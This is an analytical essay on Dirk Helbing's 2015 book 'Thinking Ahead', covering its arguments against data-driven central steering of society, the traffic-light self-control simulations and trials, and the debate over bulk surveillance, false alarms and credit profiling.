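# Dirk Helbing's "Thinking Ahead" (2015): Big Data, Central Control, Privacy and the Participatory Market Society

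## The book, its author and its place in his work

*Thinking Ahead* (2015) is a collection of thirteen essays and white papers by Dirk Helbing, a physicist who became professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich. Springer published it in April 2015 as an e-book and a 194-page paperback. Helbing wrote the pieces between 2008 and 2014, responding first to the financial crisis and then to the growth of big data, the very large, fast-growing and varied data sets that people generate by using phones, bank cards and websites. He argues that no central authority can run a complex society well, however much data it holds, and that mass surveillance does harm without providing security. He proposes instead a "participatory market society", in which people would organise both economic activity and its regulation from the bottom up.

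Helbing calls the volume a booklet, and it is loosely organized. Most of the chapters first appeared as blog posts, magazine articles or project papers, and they overlap. They fall into three groups, though Helbing does not divide them that way.

| Group | Chapter | First page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crises and economics | 2. Lost Robustness | 27 |
| | 3. How and Why Our Conventional Economic Thinking Causes Global Crises | 39 |
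| | 4. "Networked Minds" Require a Fundamentally New Kind of Economics | 53 |
| | 5. A New Kind of Economy is Born | 57 |
| | 6. Global Networks Must be Redesigned | 67 |
| Big data and surveillance | 1. Introduction: Have We Opened Pandora's Box? | 1 |
| | 7. Big Data: A Powerful New Resource for the Twenty-first Century | 75 |
| | 8. Google as God? | 83 |
| | 9. From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology | 95 |
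| | 10. Big Data Society: Age of Reputation or Age of Discrimination? | 103 |
| Remedies | 11. Big Data, Privacy, and Trusted Web | 115 |
| | 12. What the Digital Revolution Means for Us | 177 |
| | 13. Creating ("Making") a Planetary Nervous System as Citizen Web | 189 |

In the economic chapters, Helbing blames the crisis partly on bad theory. Chapter 3 lists ten common assumptions, including that the economy tends towards equilibrium and that selfish behaviour benefits everyone, with an objection to each. The book is oddly proportioned, as chapter 4 takes four pages while chapter 11 takes about a third of the book (pages 115 to 176). In chapter 11, Helbing lists the personal data that people leave behind, defends privacy, describes methods for analysing data without exposing anyone, proposes new laws, and sets out a design for a "trusted web" in which users would control their own data.

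### Complex systems and self-organisation

Helbing came to the study of society through his work on crowds and traffic. He studied physics and mathematics in Göttingen and wrote his diploma thesis on pedestrians. In 1992 he completed a doctorate in Stuttgart on mathematical models of social processes, and then worked on traffic. From 2000 he directed an institute for transport and economics at Dresden University of Technology, and in 2007 he moved to Zurich. In his best-known model, the social force model, each pedestrian behaves like a particle that is pulled towards a destination and pushed away from walls and other people. When two streams of these simulated pedestrians meet in a corridor, they form lanes, as real pedestrians do, without anyone planning or intending it.

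Self-organisation is the emergence of collective patterns from local interactions. The behaviour of a complex system arises in this way, so nobody can infer it by studying the parts separately. Helbing (2013), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on his research programme, illustrated the point with dense traffic on a circular road. Every driver wants to keep moving, but one brakes a little, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, the next brakes harder still, and eventually somebody stops. The jam forms without an accident or a bottleneck, because of the way each driver responds to the car in front.

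Self-organisation can produce traffic jams as readily as orderly lanes. Helbing therefore recommends letting people interact freely, but under rules chosen so that a good pattern emerges. He calls this self-regulation and gives the everyday example of cutting a cake. The first piece will often be the biggest if the person who cuts may take it, but if the cutter must take the last piece, the slices come out equal without supervision. The self-organising traffic lights that Helbing helped to develop in Dresden apply the same principle to road traffic.

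In the same article he argues that the principle can be scaled up to systems of almost any size and kind. That is a large step from a traffic junction, where all the drivers want to get through, because citizens disagree about what they want and somebody has to choose the rules.

### From a newspaper article to FuturICT

The earliest piece in the book dates from March 2008, when Helbing, Markus Christen and James Breiding wrote a newspaper article to warn that the financial system had become unstable. By Helbing's account, editors found the analysis too complex. Lehman Brothers collapsed that September. (The article is almost certainly chapter 2. Helbing's introduction sends the reader to chapter 4 for it, but several of its cross-references are wrong.)

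In October 2008 the OECD held a forum on complexity science in Erice, Sicily, where Helbing argued that nobody understood the economy or society well enough to manage the coming crisis. He said governments should therefore fund social science on the same scale as particle physics. He called the project a "knowledge accelerator", after physicists' particle accelerators, and compared it to an Apollo programme aimed at the Earth.

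The European Commission then funded a preparatory project, VISIONEER, which produced four white papers. In one of them, *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crises* (2010), Helbing and Balietti called for large-scale data mining. They wanted "crisis observatories" to predict financial crashes, conflicts and epidemics, and real-time measurement of qualities such as trust, cooperativeness and compliance. They also proposed that companies operating under state licence should have to open their data to researchers. They cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from search queries, as a success. Yet the same paper has a long section on ethics, which gives some twenty reasons why honest people need privacy. The section's headings return almost word for word in chapter 11 of *Thinking Ahead*, which is the book's longest chapter and its fullest defence of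 privacy.

FuturICT was the attempt to build the accelerator. The Commission had announced a competition for "flagship" projects, each of which would receive about one billion euros over ten years. *The FuturIcT Knowledge Accelerator* (2010), an early version of the bid, promised a Living Earth Simulator, which would model the planet's economy and society with up to ten billion interacting agents, or simulated individuals, enough to represent everyone alive. The computing power was to grow a hundredfold between 2013 and 2019. Later versions added a Planetary Nervous System, a network of sensors to measure the state of the world in real time, and a Global Participatory Platform to give everyone access to these instruments. Helbing, who chaired the scientific committee, says that thousands of researchers and hundreds of universities supported the project, and that 90 million euros of matching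 funds were ready for the first thirty months.

FuturICT was one of six finalists, but on 28 January 2013 the European Commission chose two others, one on graphene and one on modelling the human brain, as the EU's research information service, CORDIS, reported in *Flagships of Science*. In the introduction to *Thinking Ahead*, Helbing wonders whether governments had turned against an open and privacy-respecting approach and meant to invest in secret projects instead. He offers this only as a possibility and gives no evidence for it, and four of the six finalists had to lose in any case.

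Helbing says that this worry led him to write "Google as God?" in Seville over the Easter holidays of 2012, shortly before Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, exposed the mass surveillance of phone and internet traffic. The year is almost certainly a slip for 2013, when Easter Sunday fell on 31 March. The preprint, Helbing (2013), dates from 11 April 2013. The essay opens with remarks by a CIA technology chief about trying to collect everything and keep it for ever, for which Helbing cites web pages from March 2013. He also mentions the affair of the CIA director David Petraeus, which became public only in November 2012. Helbing wrote the essay in response to FuturICT's defeat, which came nine months after Easter 2012.

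The correction matters a little because Helbing emphasizes in the introduction that he anticipated events. He warned of the "omniscient" state about two months before Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013, not fourteen, as his own date implies. He was also building on what American officials were already saying in public.

### A plan to simulate society and a book that distrusts such plans

The 2010 FuturICT bid is hard to reconcile with Helbing's 2013 essay "Google as God?". The bid proposed rooms where politicians could simulate their policies, as well as "moral sensors" and "compliance detectors" to register changing norms. Steven Bishop, who coordinated FuturICT, described it as a "policy wind tunnel" that would gather and process data on a massive scale. In *The Machine That Would Predict the Future*, Weinberger (2011) introduced the project to readers of Scientific American as a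 possible crystal ball. In the essay, Helbing mocks the dream that supercomputers and big data could make the best decisions for everyone. He writes that only a very simple society could be optimised from the top down, and asks who would want to live in it.

Helbing replies that FuturICT was never meant to be that machine. In a letter in German defending the project, he insisted that it had nothing to do with crystal balls or forecasting the future, and that he knew of no other project that took the ethical questions more seriously. In his 2013 introduction he described an open, decentralised platform under democratic control, which would let people explore the side effects of a decision before they took it. The documents partly support him. The 2010 bid already called for peer-to-peer systems that need no central facility, and for artificial data sets with the statistical properties of the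 real ones but no identifiable people in them. Helbing also never turned against data as such. Even in "Google as God?" he says that managing a complex system takes plenty of reliable real-time data, for short-term forecasts and for the feedback that keeps the system on course. In a June 2012 talk, *A New Kind of Socio-Inspired Technology*, Helbing (2012) proposed that engineers copy society's own means of self-organisation, such as trust and reputation. As late as June 2014, in *What the digital revolution means for us*, Helbing (2014) was still asking for an Apollo-like programme, now with a "Space Agency" for information technology.

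The dispute is therefore about who controls the instruments, and Helbing's answer is weaker than he supposes, because openness determines who may look at a simulator of society but not what a government or a company could do with it. Nobody built the simulator, so its safeguards were never tested. In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, a paper he released in the same month as the book, Helbing (2015) warned that powerful tools always attract people who strive for power, and that no protection against serious misuse is fully reliable. He was writing about super-intelligent machines, but the warning applies just as well to FuturICT's Living Earth Simulator. Perhaps he came to see this, since the only FuturICT instrument with its own chapter in *Thinking Ahead* is the Planetary Nervous System, which he presents as a network for citizens to build and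 run.

### Reception

Most of the praise for the book comes from its own front matter, where Springer printed endorsements from four people who responded to different things in it. Alex Pentland of MIT, whose own book *Social Physics* is about what big data can reveal of social life, welcomed the prospect of managing societies "much better than we are currently able to do", which is close to the hope that Helbing attacks in several chapters. Eve Mitleton-Kelly, who studies complexity at the London School of Economics, found the concerns about big data "truly frightening" and hoped for timely action. The science writer Philip Ball was the most guarded, and said that the consequences for global governance could be significant "if even a fraction of these ideas pay off". The fourth endorsement came from the economist Paul Ormerod.

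Springer used these endorsements as advertising. Its press release, *Thought-provoking contributions on the future of society* (2015), describes the essays largely in Pentland's words without naming him. The German physics portal pro-physik.de ran a notice in September 2015 under the book's title, *Thinking Ahead* (2015), but the publisher wrote the text.

Independent reviews are scarce. Sandhya Jane reviewed the book for *Computing Reviews* in September 2015, and Springer quotes one sentence in which she calls it "a most compelling and stimulating read", with useful references for policy makers, companies and individuals. Because the publisher chose that sentence, it cannot show what she thought of the arguments. The book's ideas reached a wider public through the shorter, angrier texts that followed.

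### From surveillance to manipulation

The chief danger in *Thinking Ahead* is surveillance by an authority. Helbing returns to it in the April 2015 paper, where he argues that if big data let the state find every small mistake, it could punish all of them. He even reproduces a 40-franc speeding notice that the Zurich police sent him for driving one kilometre per hour too fast, though he says he was not at the wheel. The paper's newer subject is manipulation. A company or a government collects a profile of a person, works out how that person thinks and responds, and then chooses what to show them, so that they do what it wants but believe the decision was their own. In a footnote Helbing calls the two kinds of regime "Big Brother" and "Big Manipulator".

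Helbing thinks two things make manipulation worse. First, if a system leads someone to make a bad decision, it is unclear who should be held responsible. Second, manipulation undermines the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many separate guesses to average out close to the truth. This depends on people judging independently, which they no longer do when one system influences them all at once. Helbing is less careful about how well manipulation works. He writes, without citing a source, that predictions of individual behaviour seem to succeed in more than 90% of cases. A few pages later he stresses how often big-data methods misclassify people, and Google Flu Trends, the success story of 2010, has become an example of poor prediction.

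Helbing and Balietti had already raised this worry, warning that companies which know their customers' preferences may try to manipulate their choices, and "Google as God?" has a passage on personalised advertising and paid "friends". The worry then became more prominent in Helbing's work. By the end of 2015 it was central to the "Digital Manifesto", a joint appeal with Helbing as lead author, which appeared in the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* and later in English as Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* The manifesto criticises "big nudging", which combines big data with "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to steer people without forbidding them anything. A government could use big nudging to guide citizens towards healthier or greener behaviour without asking them. The signatories saw a trend from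 programming computers to programming people, and in response they proposed ten principles, including decentralised information systems, filters that users control themselves, and support for social and economic diversity.

The manifesto contains a tension that runs through much of Helbing's later work. Its signatories call attempts to optimise public opinion doomed, because opinions form in ways too complex to control, yet they also warn that whoever controls the technology can win elections. Both claims can be true, since swinging some undecided voters on one day is far easier than running a society for decades. But they need different evidence, and proof that central planning fails would not rule out election manipulation.

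Helbing had meanwhile been drafting another book, *Digital Society*, and posting its chapters on the FuturICT blog. Its chapter on big data has the same heading as chapter 7 of *Thinking Ahead*. The acknowledged successor to *Thinking Ahead* is *Towards Digital Enlightenment* (2018), an eighteen-chapter volume that Helbing edited for Springer. According to the publisher's description, mass surveillance was the danger at the time of the earlier book, and the threats have since diversified. Companies now hold profiles of almost everyone, according to the description, and use them to influence votes as well as purchases.

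From 2017 a European research-funding scheme supported FuturICT 2.0, a far smaller successor to FuturICT. It dealt with digital democracy and with "Finance 4.0", a payment system that combines networked sensors with blockchain technology to reward socially and environmentally useful behaviour.

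## Can a society be steered from the centre with data?

Helbing opposes what he calls a "benevolent dictator", a well-meaning central authority that would use data to decide for everyone. The idea has some merit, because people who decide separately see only a small part of the situation and often ignore how their choices affect others. A driver picks the fastest road without considering the delay to the cars behind, and a bank may lend without knowing how much the borrower owes elsewhere. An authority that could see all the traffic, or all the debts, could allow for these effects and act before problems spread. *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* (Helbing, 2015) describes the hope that anyone who could measure everything, and had enough computing power, might correct the course of the world in real time and rule it "like a wise king".

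Some economists have defended a version of central steering with data since the early days of computing. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and argued that a computer could quickly solve the equations that markets solve by trial and error. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued that planners could work out what a whole economy needs to produce. Each product uses only a few others directly, so repeated approximation gets close enough to the answer.

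Chile tried computer-aided planning in the early 1970s. Factories regularly reported their output to a control centre, which told them how to adjust it. In a later essay, *Machine Intelligence*, Helbing concedes that the system worked surprisingly well for its time and helped the government through a general strike. A military coup overthrew the government in September 1973, so nobody found out how well the system would have worked over a longer period.

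In newer versions of the idea, the planner is a machine. Helbing mentions experts who hope to fix the world's problems with big data, perhaps even with an artificial "superintelligence" that learns from the data by itself. In *Machine Intelligence*, he says Singapore already governs with large amounts of data about its citizens, though he attributes the country's success partly to low taxes and imported innovations.

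Governing a society differs from completing a single task, such as driving a car. This matters for Helbing's case because his best evidence comes from a traffic task and his conclusion is about governing.

### Cascades and the crisis of 2008

Helbing starts from how failures spread. When a bank fails, its lenders lose money. Some of them fail in turn, and others stop lending to protect themselves, which brings down firms that had no dealings with the first bank. Helbing calls this a cascade and sees the same pattern in traffic jams, crowd disasters and epidemics. Even competent, well-informed leaders can lose control, because the damage depends on how the parts are connected.

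His main example is the financial crisis, for which Helbing gives a cost of about 14 trillion dollars. He had warned in March 2008 that the financial system was unstable, and the title of chapter 6 is his remedy: "Global Networks Must be Redesigned". Helbing (2014), in *BIG DATA*, a set of blog posts that includes versions of other chapters, adds that financiers trusted their models too much and made excessive use of credit default swaps. When the losses came, trust collapsed and lending stopped. (He describes the swaps as packages of risk that buyers did not understand. That fits collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans. A credit default swap is a kind of insurance against a borrower's failure to repay.)

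Helbing would divide such networks into modules, with many links inside each module and few between them, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread to the next. He also wants spare capacity and more local autonomy. He accepts that a hierarchy can be efficient while its parts work reliably, but thinks a single faulty link in the chain of command may be enough to lose control.

The 2008 financial crisis is good evidence that tight links are dangerous, but it does little to discredit central steering, because no central planner ran the system that failed. Banks and investors built the links themselves, each for its own reasons, and governments and central banks stopped the collapse with emergency loans and guarantees. A defender of planning could fairly reply that the crisis shows the need for somebody who can see the whole network. Helbing partly answers this in "Google as God?", where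 he treats the financial system as a warning of how easily people choose the wrong rules for a self-organising system. But somebody has to choose better rules, and a limit on how much banks may owe one another would probably have to come from a central authority.

### Computation, change and diversity

Even an authority with perfect data would have to work out what to do. If each traffic light in a city had only ten possible settings, three lights would have a thousand combinations, and a hundred lights would have a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Finding the best combination is an NP-hard problem. Computer scientists generally assume that no method can solve every case of such a problem exactly in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. Helbing concludes that all the computers in the world will never be able to optimise the economy and society in real time, since supercomputers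 cannot even optimise a big city's traffic lights that quickly.

Engineers therefore calculate traffic-light plans in advance for typical conditions, such as the morning rush hour or a football match. But according to *Economics 2.0* (Helbing, 2013), the number of cars waiting at a light varies by about as much as its average, so a plan that is perfect for the average rarely suits the actual traffic.

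Helbing argues that central control will become less effective over time because, as people connect more things, complexity grows faster than the volume of data and much faster than processing power. He gives no measure of complexity that would let anyone check this. The number of possible connections does grow very quickly, but most of them are weak or absent, which is why Cockshott and Cottrell thought the planner's calculations were manageable. Helbing's modules depend on the same fact, but if a society divides into loosely connected parts, a planner can take advantage of that too.

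Helbing also argues that central direction erodes the diversity a society needs to adapt. When people do things in many different ways, some of those ways will probably still work after a shock, and someone may already have the solution to a new problem. Helbing writes that if everyone did what a super-intelligent institution thought right, they would be like children who always obey their parents and never learn to decide for themselves. As evidence, he says that capitalism beat communism because innovation comes mainly from below, and that virtual game worlds with automatic penalties are less innovative, but he gives no figures.

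This is plausible, but the Cold War rivals differed in many ways besides how they made decisions. Central programmes have also produced major innovations, including the Apollo programme, which Helbing cites as a model. And a planner who understood the value of diversity could protect it, for example by having different regions try different policies.

### The traffic-light simulations

Helbing relies on his work with the traffic engineer Stefan Lämmer as evidence that local control can beat central control. In *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, Lämmer and Helbing (2008) took their idea from pedestrians at a narrow passage. When two crowds meet there, the direction of movement switches back and forth as if a traffic light were controlling it. Pressure builds on the side where people are waiting and falls on the side where they are getting through. They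 gave each road at an intersection a numerical version of this pressure.

Sensors report the approaching cars, and a controller at the intersection calculates a short way ahead how many cars will arrive on each road and how much green time they will need. Under the waiting-time rule, it gives green to the road with the highest priority:

priority = n / (p + s + g)

Here n is the number of cars expected to clear, s is the time still needed to switch safely to green, and g is the green time needed to clear those cars. The penalty p accounts for interrupting the road that has green now, and is zero for that road.

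The formula comes from comparing two options. If the controller finishes serving road 1, every car on road 2 waits in the meantime. If it switches at once, the cars on road 1 wait while road 2 clears, and they lose further time when the light switches back. The controller picks whichever option adds less total waiting. When a group of cars comes within range, n jumps and the light can turn green just in time for them, so green waves can form without a plan.

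Under the critical-queue rule, a road goes on a priority list once its queue passes a critical length. The controller gives each listed road a green light in order, until its queue clears or it reaches its maximum green time. A road's critical length shrinks while it waits for green and eventually reaches zero, so even a single car gets its turn. The combined control uses the critical-queue rule when any road is on the list and the waiting-time rule otherwise.

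Lämmer and Helbing first simulated one intersection, where two busy two-lane roads met two side streets that each carried 180 cars an hour. Only one road could have green at a time, and each switch took five seconds. For comparison, they used a fixed 120-second cycle that served the roads in a constant order and divided the green time in proportion to their traffic. They measured the average total length of the queues over a simulated hour. They measured traffic as utilisation, the share of time the intersection would need to serve every car if switching took no time.

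| Control | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cycle | Longer queues than under the waiting-time rule | Stable queues, but longer than under the combined control |
| Waiting-time rule alone | Shorter queues than under the fixed cycle | Queues grow out of control above a utilisation of 0.6 |
| Critical-queue rule alone | Longer queues than under the fixed cycle | Stable queues, but longer than under the fixed cycle |
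| Combined control | Shorter queues than under the fixed cycle | Shorter queues than under the fixed cycle |

The two rules work well together in heavy traffic, though each does badly alone. The waiting-time rule fails because it favours short-term gains. A two-lane road clears twice as many cars per second of green as a one-lane road, so the rule keeps giving main roads priority, and side streets get green too seldom or too briefly. The critical-queue rule prevents this, but used alone it leaves cars standing until their queue becomes critical. The combined control applies the critical-queue rule only when a queue has become critical, and can use the remaining time to reduce waiting as much as possible. Lämmer and Helbing calculate that the combined control keeps queues from growing without limit up to a utilisation of 0.83.

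They then simulated an irregular nine-by-nine road network. The combined control again produced shorter queues than a fixed cycle, now 90 seconds long, and the gain was larger than at the single intersection. The advantage held until about 18,700 cars an hour were entering the network. Above that rate, the first intersections overloaded and the queues kept growing under both methods.

### From intersections to people

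In *Economics 2.0*, Helbing applies these results to society. The fixed cycle stands for a central regulator, the waiting-time rule for a selfish individual, and the combined control for a considerate one, his "homo socialis". He concludes that self-regulation from below can outperform a central regulator even when the regulator's data are complete and reliable. In *A New Kind of Economy is Born* (2013), the essay behind chapter 5, he uses the same comparison to suggest that a self-regulating economy could bring gains like those from replacing central planning with markets.

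The labels fit the simulations badly. The waiting-time rule broke down even at an intersection with no neighbours, because it neglected that intersection's side streets, so selfishness towards neighbours cannot have been the reason. Helbing says the critical-queue rule is considerate because a long queue can back up and block the intersection behind it, but the 2008 model leaves out such blockages. A separate test with two linked intersections supports him better. A rule that cleared each queue completely before switching worked well at either intersection alone, but made the queues grow without limit once the two were linked. The combined control kept the queues stable.

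The simulation also used a weak form of central control for comparison. The traffic lights in the network ran on fixed cycles that started at random times relative to one another, whereas a real traffic centre would coordinate them into green waves. The simulation therefore compared flexible control with rigid control more than local control with central control. However, Helbing says the local method also outperforms an optimised cycle whose green times adapt to the traffic, citing later work with Lämmer.

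The computational argument also favours local control less than Helbing thinks. Lämmer and Helbing aim for a good solution rather than the best one. They argue that a method that reached 95% (an illustrative figure) of the best possible performance in real time would beat a perfect plan for an average situation that never occurs. A central planner can settle for 95% too. They also present their method as the first concrete version of an earlier patent, which would divide a city into areas, find several good solutions for each, and choose the combination that works best for the whole network. A person or computer would still have to compare those combinations across the whole city.

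Lämmer and Helbing designed the local rules: they chose the goal, wrote the formula and set the longest permitted wait. They call the critical-queue rule a "supervisory" mechanism. Their result supports a division of labour in which a central designer sets the rules and local controllers handle the details. This is close to Helbing's recommendation to find the right rules of the game, but some way from regulation "from the bottom up".

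### Trials on real streets

Later tests compared Lämmer's control with stronger alternatives. TU Dresden (2009) reported a simulation of a notoriously difficult part of the city, where several engineering firms and the city itself had already tuned the lights. Lämmer's control cut the time that buses and trams spent waiting at lights by more than half, but he also had data from extra detectors further up the road, so some of the gain may have come from better information. Byrne (2010), in *Traffic 'should dictate lights'*, reported waiting times 56% shorter for buses and trams, 36% shorter for pedestrians and 9% shorter for cars and trucks in a simulation based on Dresden's city centre. Helbing and Lämmer put the general reduction in delays at 10 to 30%, again in simulations. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel had to extend the published method before it could cope with ordinary street conditions such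 as several lanes per signal, short periods of overload, and roads that can safely have green at the same time.

The Swiss city of Lucerne tried a system with the same name, "self-control", at two neighbouring junctions in January 2020. An engineering firm had developed it, and the city's report does not mention Lämmer or Helbing. Every second, the system recalculates which streams of traffic should get a green light, within fixed limits on waiting times. It ran for one week, and the old control, which could already lengthen green phases or change their order, ran for another. According to Stadt Luzern's *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* (2020), the average wait for cars fell from 35 to 29 seconds at one junction and from 37 to 23 at the other. Pedestrians' waits fell from 31 to 22 seconds at the first junction, but only from 35 to 34 at the second. Buses did not lose time at either.

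This is better evidence than the simulations because it comes from real cars and people. But it covers only two weeks in one winter, and the sources disagree about which week the new system ran. The city says it ran in the first week, while the scientific evaluation, *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung* (Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas, 2020), shows it running in the second, from the evening of 19 January. More importantly, two junctions cannot show whether local control would work better than a good central system across a whole city. Engineers in Hamburg and Bremerhaven came closer to testing this when they compared network-wide control with local rules on real streets. Neither was clearly better, though the network-wide systems did slightly better at some times of day.

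### Prediction is not control

In a 2013 essay, Helbing ruled out optimising society even though he forecast that supercomputers would exceed the performance of human brains within ten years. Whether the forecast came true on time depends on what "performance" means, since estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. If he meant intellectual work, he was a little early. By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

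An AI planner with such abilities might forecast events well, but it could still choose a bad policy or fail to get people to follow a good one. Predicting whether a country will enter a recession is different from predicting what would happen if the government cut taxes by a given amount. A forecaster can do the first by spotting familiar patterns, but the tax cut may have no precedent, and people will respond to it in ways that alter the result. Lämmer and Helbing point out that even traffic and traffic lights affect each other, so nobody can predict either very far ahead.

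The distinction also counts against Helbing's argument, because control does not always need long-range prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast, and a central bank can raise interest rates, watch what happens and adjust them again. Society's unpredictability therefore rules out a detailed ten-year plan, but not a central authority that repeatedly measures results and makes corrections.

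A fair test of the traffic claim would give local control and a modern central system the same sensors and goal, and alternate them at random across a whole city over many weeks. Helbing's argument implies that local control should do better against the central system as the network grows, and better still after accidents and road closures. If the central system kept its lead in large networks, the computational argument would be much weaker. A test in public policy would need an AI to predict the effects of several measures before different regions tried them. Some regions would follow the AI's advice and others their own judgement. Any loss of diversity might take years to appear.

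Such trials would not settle which goal to pursue. Lämmer and Helbing could minimise waiting time because nobody likes to wait, but people disagree about how much pollution to accept for growth, or how much freedom to give up for safety. Helbing points out that changing an AI system's goal often changes its results completely, so the results depend on whoever controls the system.

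## Surveillance, discrimination and the protection of privacy

An authority could use the same data to steer a society and to search for criminals, and governments usually defend bulk collection as a way to find criminals. Helbing replies that bulk collection catches few criminals and burdens many innocent people, that profiling sorts people unfairly, and that a society without privacy stops producing new ideas.

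### The case for bulk collection

In 2016 the British Parliament was debating a bill that would give the intelligence agencies four "bulk powers". They could intercept communications in bulk, obtain records of who contacted whom, hack into many devices at once, and keep large data sets about people who were mostly of no interest to them. The government asked David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, whether the agencies had a practical need for these powers. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) found a proven need for three of them. He also saw a case for large-scale hacking, but the agencies had not yet used that power.

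The main argument for bulk collection is that an agency cannot get a warrant for a suspect it has never heard of. If the police find an unknown phone number in a bomb-maker's flat, an agency that already holds everyone's call records can see at once whom that number contacted over the past months. Otherwise it has to ask one phone company after another, and some may have deleted the records. Anderson concluded that stored records were most useful for finding suspects quickly, and that they had almost certainly saved lives. The alternatives, such as sending agents into Syria, were often slower, more intrusive or more dangerous. He also argued that bulk collection does not amount to mass surveillance, because the law limits who may look at the data and why.

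Anderson's team read internal documents, examined about 60 cases and questioned about 85 officials. But the agencies chose the cases, and he delivered the report only two months after the government published his terms of reference, as the civil-liberties group Liberty (2016) pointed out. His remit also excluded whether the benefits justified the intrusion, a question the government left to Parliament.

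### The arithmetic of false alarms

Helbing treats surveillance as a test that a state applies to everyone. In the appendix to chapter 9, *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology*, Helbing (2013) imagines 2,000 terrorists in a country of 200 million. A secret service that detects 99% of them misses only 20, but if it also wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, it has 2 million false suspects.

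Suppose 100 terrorists live among 10 million people, and a test catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 99 terrorists and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a terrorist. Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when innocent people outnumber terrorists so heavily.

The example leaves out what happens after the first test. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would still flag 98 terrorists and about 1,000 innocent people, and a third would flag 97 and about 10. But real tests are rarely independent. An aid worker who often travels to war zones, for example, may trigger all of them. The harm also depends on the follow-up, because an analyst who dismisses a record after a glance does less damage than a border guard who detains someone.

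Agencies also often start from a known suspect and follow that person's contacts instead of scoring the whole population. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps from one suspect would reach a million people. America's National Security Agency (NSA) could go three steps until January 2014, when President Obama cut the limit to two.

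Helbing compares surveillance to medicine, where he says doctors test only people with symptoms. But many countries invite healthy women for breast-cancer screening. Breast cancer is far more common than terrorism, and further examination resolves most false alarms. Screening everyone can therefore make sense, but terrorism is a poor candidate for it.

Helbing's real-world figures are weaker than his arithmetic. He says he heard on television of 8 million suspects in the United States in 1996, and divides that number by his own hypothetical 2,000 terrorists to conclude that the authorities wrongly suspected 4,000 innocent people for every terrorist. In chapter 1, he says that lists of terror suspects hold a million names, most of them people with no link to terrorism. He cites the news site The Intercept, which reported in August 2014 that about 280,000 of the 680,000 people on the main American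 watchlist had no recognised affiliation with a terrorist group. That is about 41%, less than half, and it would include any terrorists who act alone. The million names were in a larger database that feeds the watchlist.

### Official findings and the law on bulk collection

Chapter 1 also says that mass surveillance has not been significantly more effective than classical police work. American findings on one large programme support this. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined the NSA's collection of domestic phone records and could not identify a single threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Helbing's appendix repeats an official claim that surveillance had prevented 50 acts of terror. That figure covered plots around the world and more than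 one programme, and the NSA's director later accepted that only 13 of the 54 cases had a link to the United States.

The watchdog's findings and Anderson's are compatible. They studied different programmes, and Anderson asked whether the powers were useful, which is easier to show than whether they changed an outcome. In 2015 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection when an agency needs to look into a new suspect's past. Helbing is right about the American phone records, but he generalises too far from them.

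Since 2015, some laws and rulings have restricted bulk surveillance and others have permitted it. Congress ended the NSA's central store of phone records in 2015, and the system that replaced it lapsed in 2020. Britain enacted all four bulk powers in 2016 and loosened the rules for some data sets in 2024. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that states may intercept communications in bulk if independent bodies authorise and supervise the process throughout, but found that Britain's earlier rules did not meet this standard. The EU's Court of Justice is stricter about states making companies keep everyone's phone and internet records. Since 2020 it has generally allowed this only for a limited time and against a serious threat to national security, with an exception for internet addresses. Bulk collection therefore remains lawful in much of Europe in 2026, under conditions that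 hardly existed when Helbing wrote.

### Profiling and faulty data

In chapter 10, *BIG DATA SOCIETY*, Helbing (2014) discusses companies that sort people into good and bad risks. The two groups overlap, so any dividing line puts some people on the wrong side. A bank might charge someone more because a neighbour defaulted, and a health insurer might raise a premium because the neighbours do not jog. Small changes in a model's settings can also move many people across the line, so a decision that looks scientific may be partly arbitrary.

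The data may also be wrong. In *Big Data, Privacy, and Trusted Web*, the basis of chapter 11, Helbing and Balietti (2011) describe how a customer who pays off a whole contract early could get a bad mark because the system registers only an "interruption of contract".

Helbing says in chapter 1 that about half of personal data sets contain mistakes. His source is a German news article from August 2014, whose headline reports errors in every second file from Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency. The figure therefore comes from a test of one company's files and does not measure errors in personal data in general. An earlier study of files on 100 people from four agencies found gaps and errors in all four agencies' data, according to the banking magazine bank und markt (2009). Schufa's chief executive objected there that some of these errors could not matter, such as wrong account numbers,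 which Schufa does not use to calculate a score.

The objection is fair, but outsiders cannot easily check how much the other errors matter. In a question to the German government, members of parliament complained of high error rates and opaque methods (Bundestag, 2014). Schufa has since introduced a new score, and *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, still deals with complaints about the score's transparency. Schufa holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany.

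Helbing would have regulators set quality standards for data mining, as they do for medicines, and he offers a formula for the overall benefit B of a classification:

B = N₁(A + βD) − N₂(D + αA) − E

Here N₁ is the number of people whom a company classes as good risks, and β is the share of them who are really bad risks. N₂ is the number it classes as bad risks, and α is the share of them who are really good. People in the first class gain an advantage A, and people in the second suffer a disadvantage D. A good risk in the wrong class loses twice, by suffering D and missing A. E is the extra damage done by bad risks who slip through. (In the blog version of the chapter, Helbing subtracts a cost that he has already made negative, which would count harm as a benefit. The formula above corrects the sign.)

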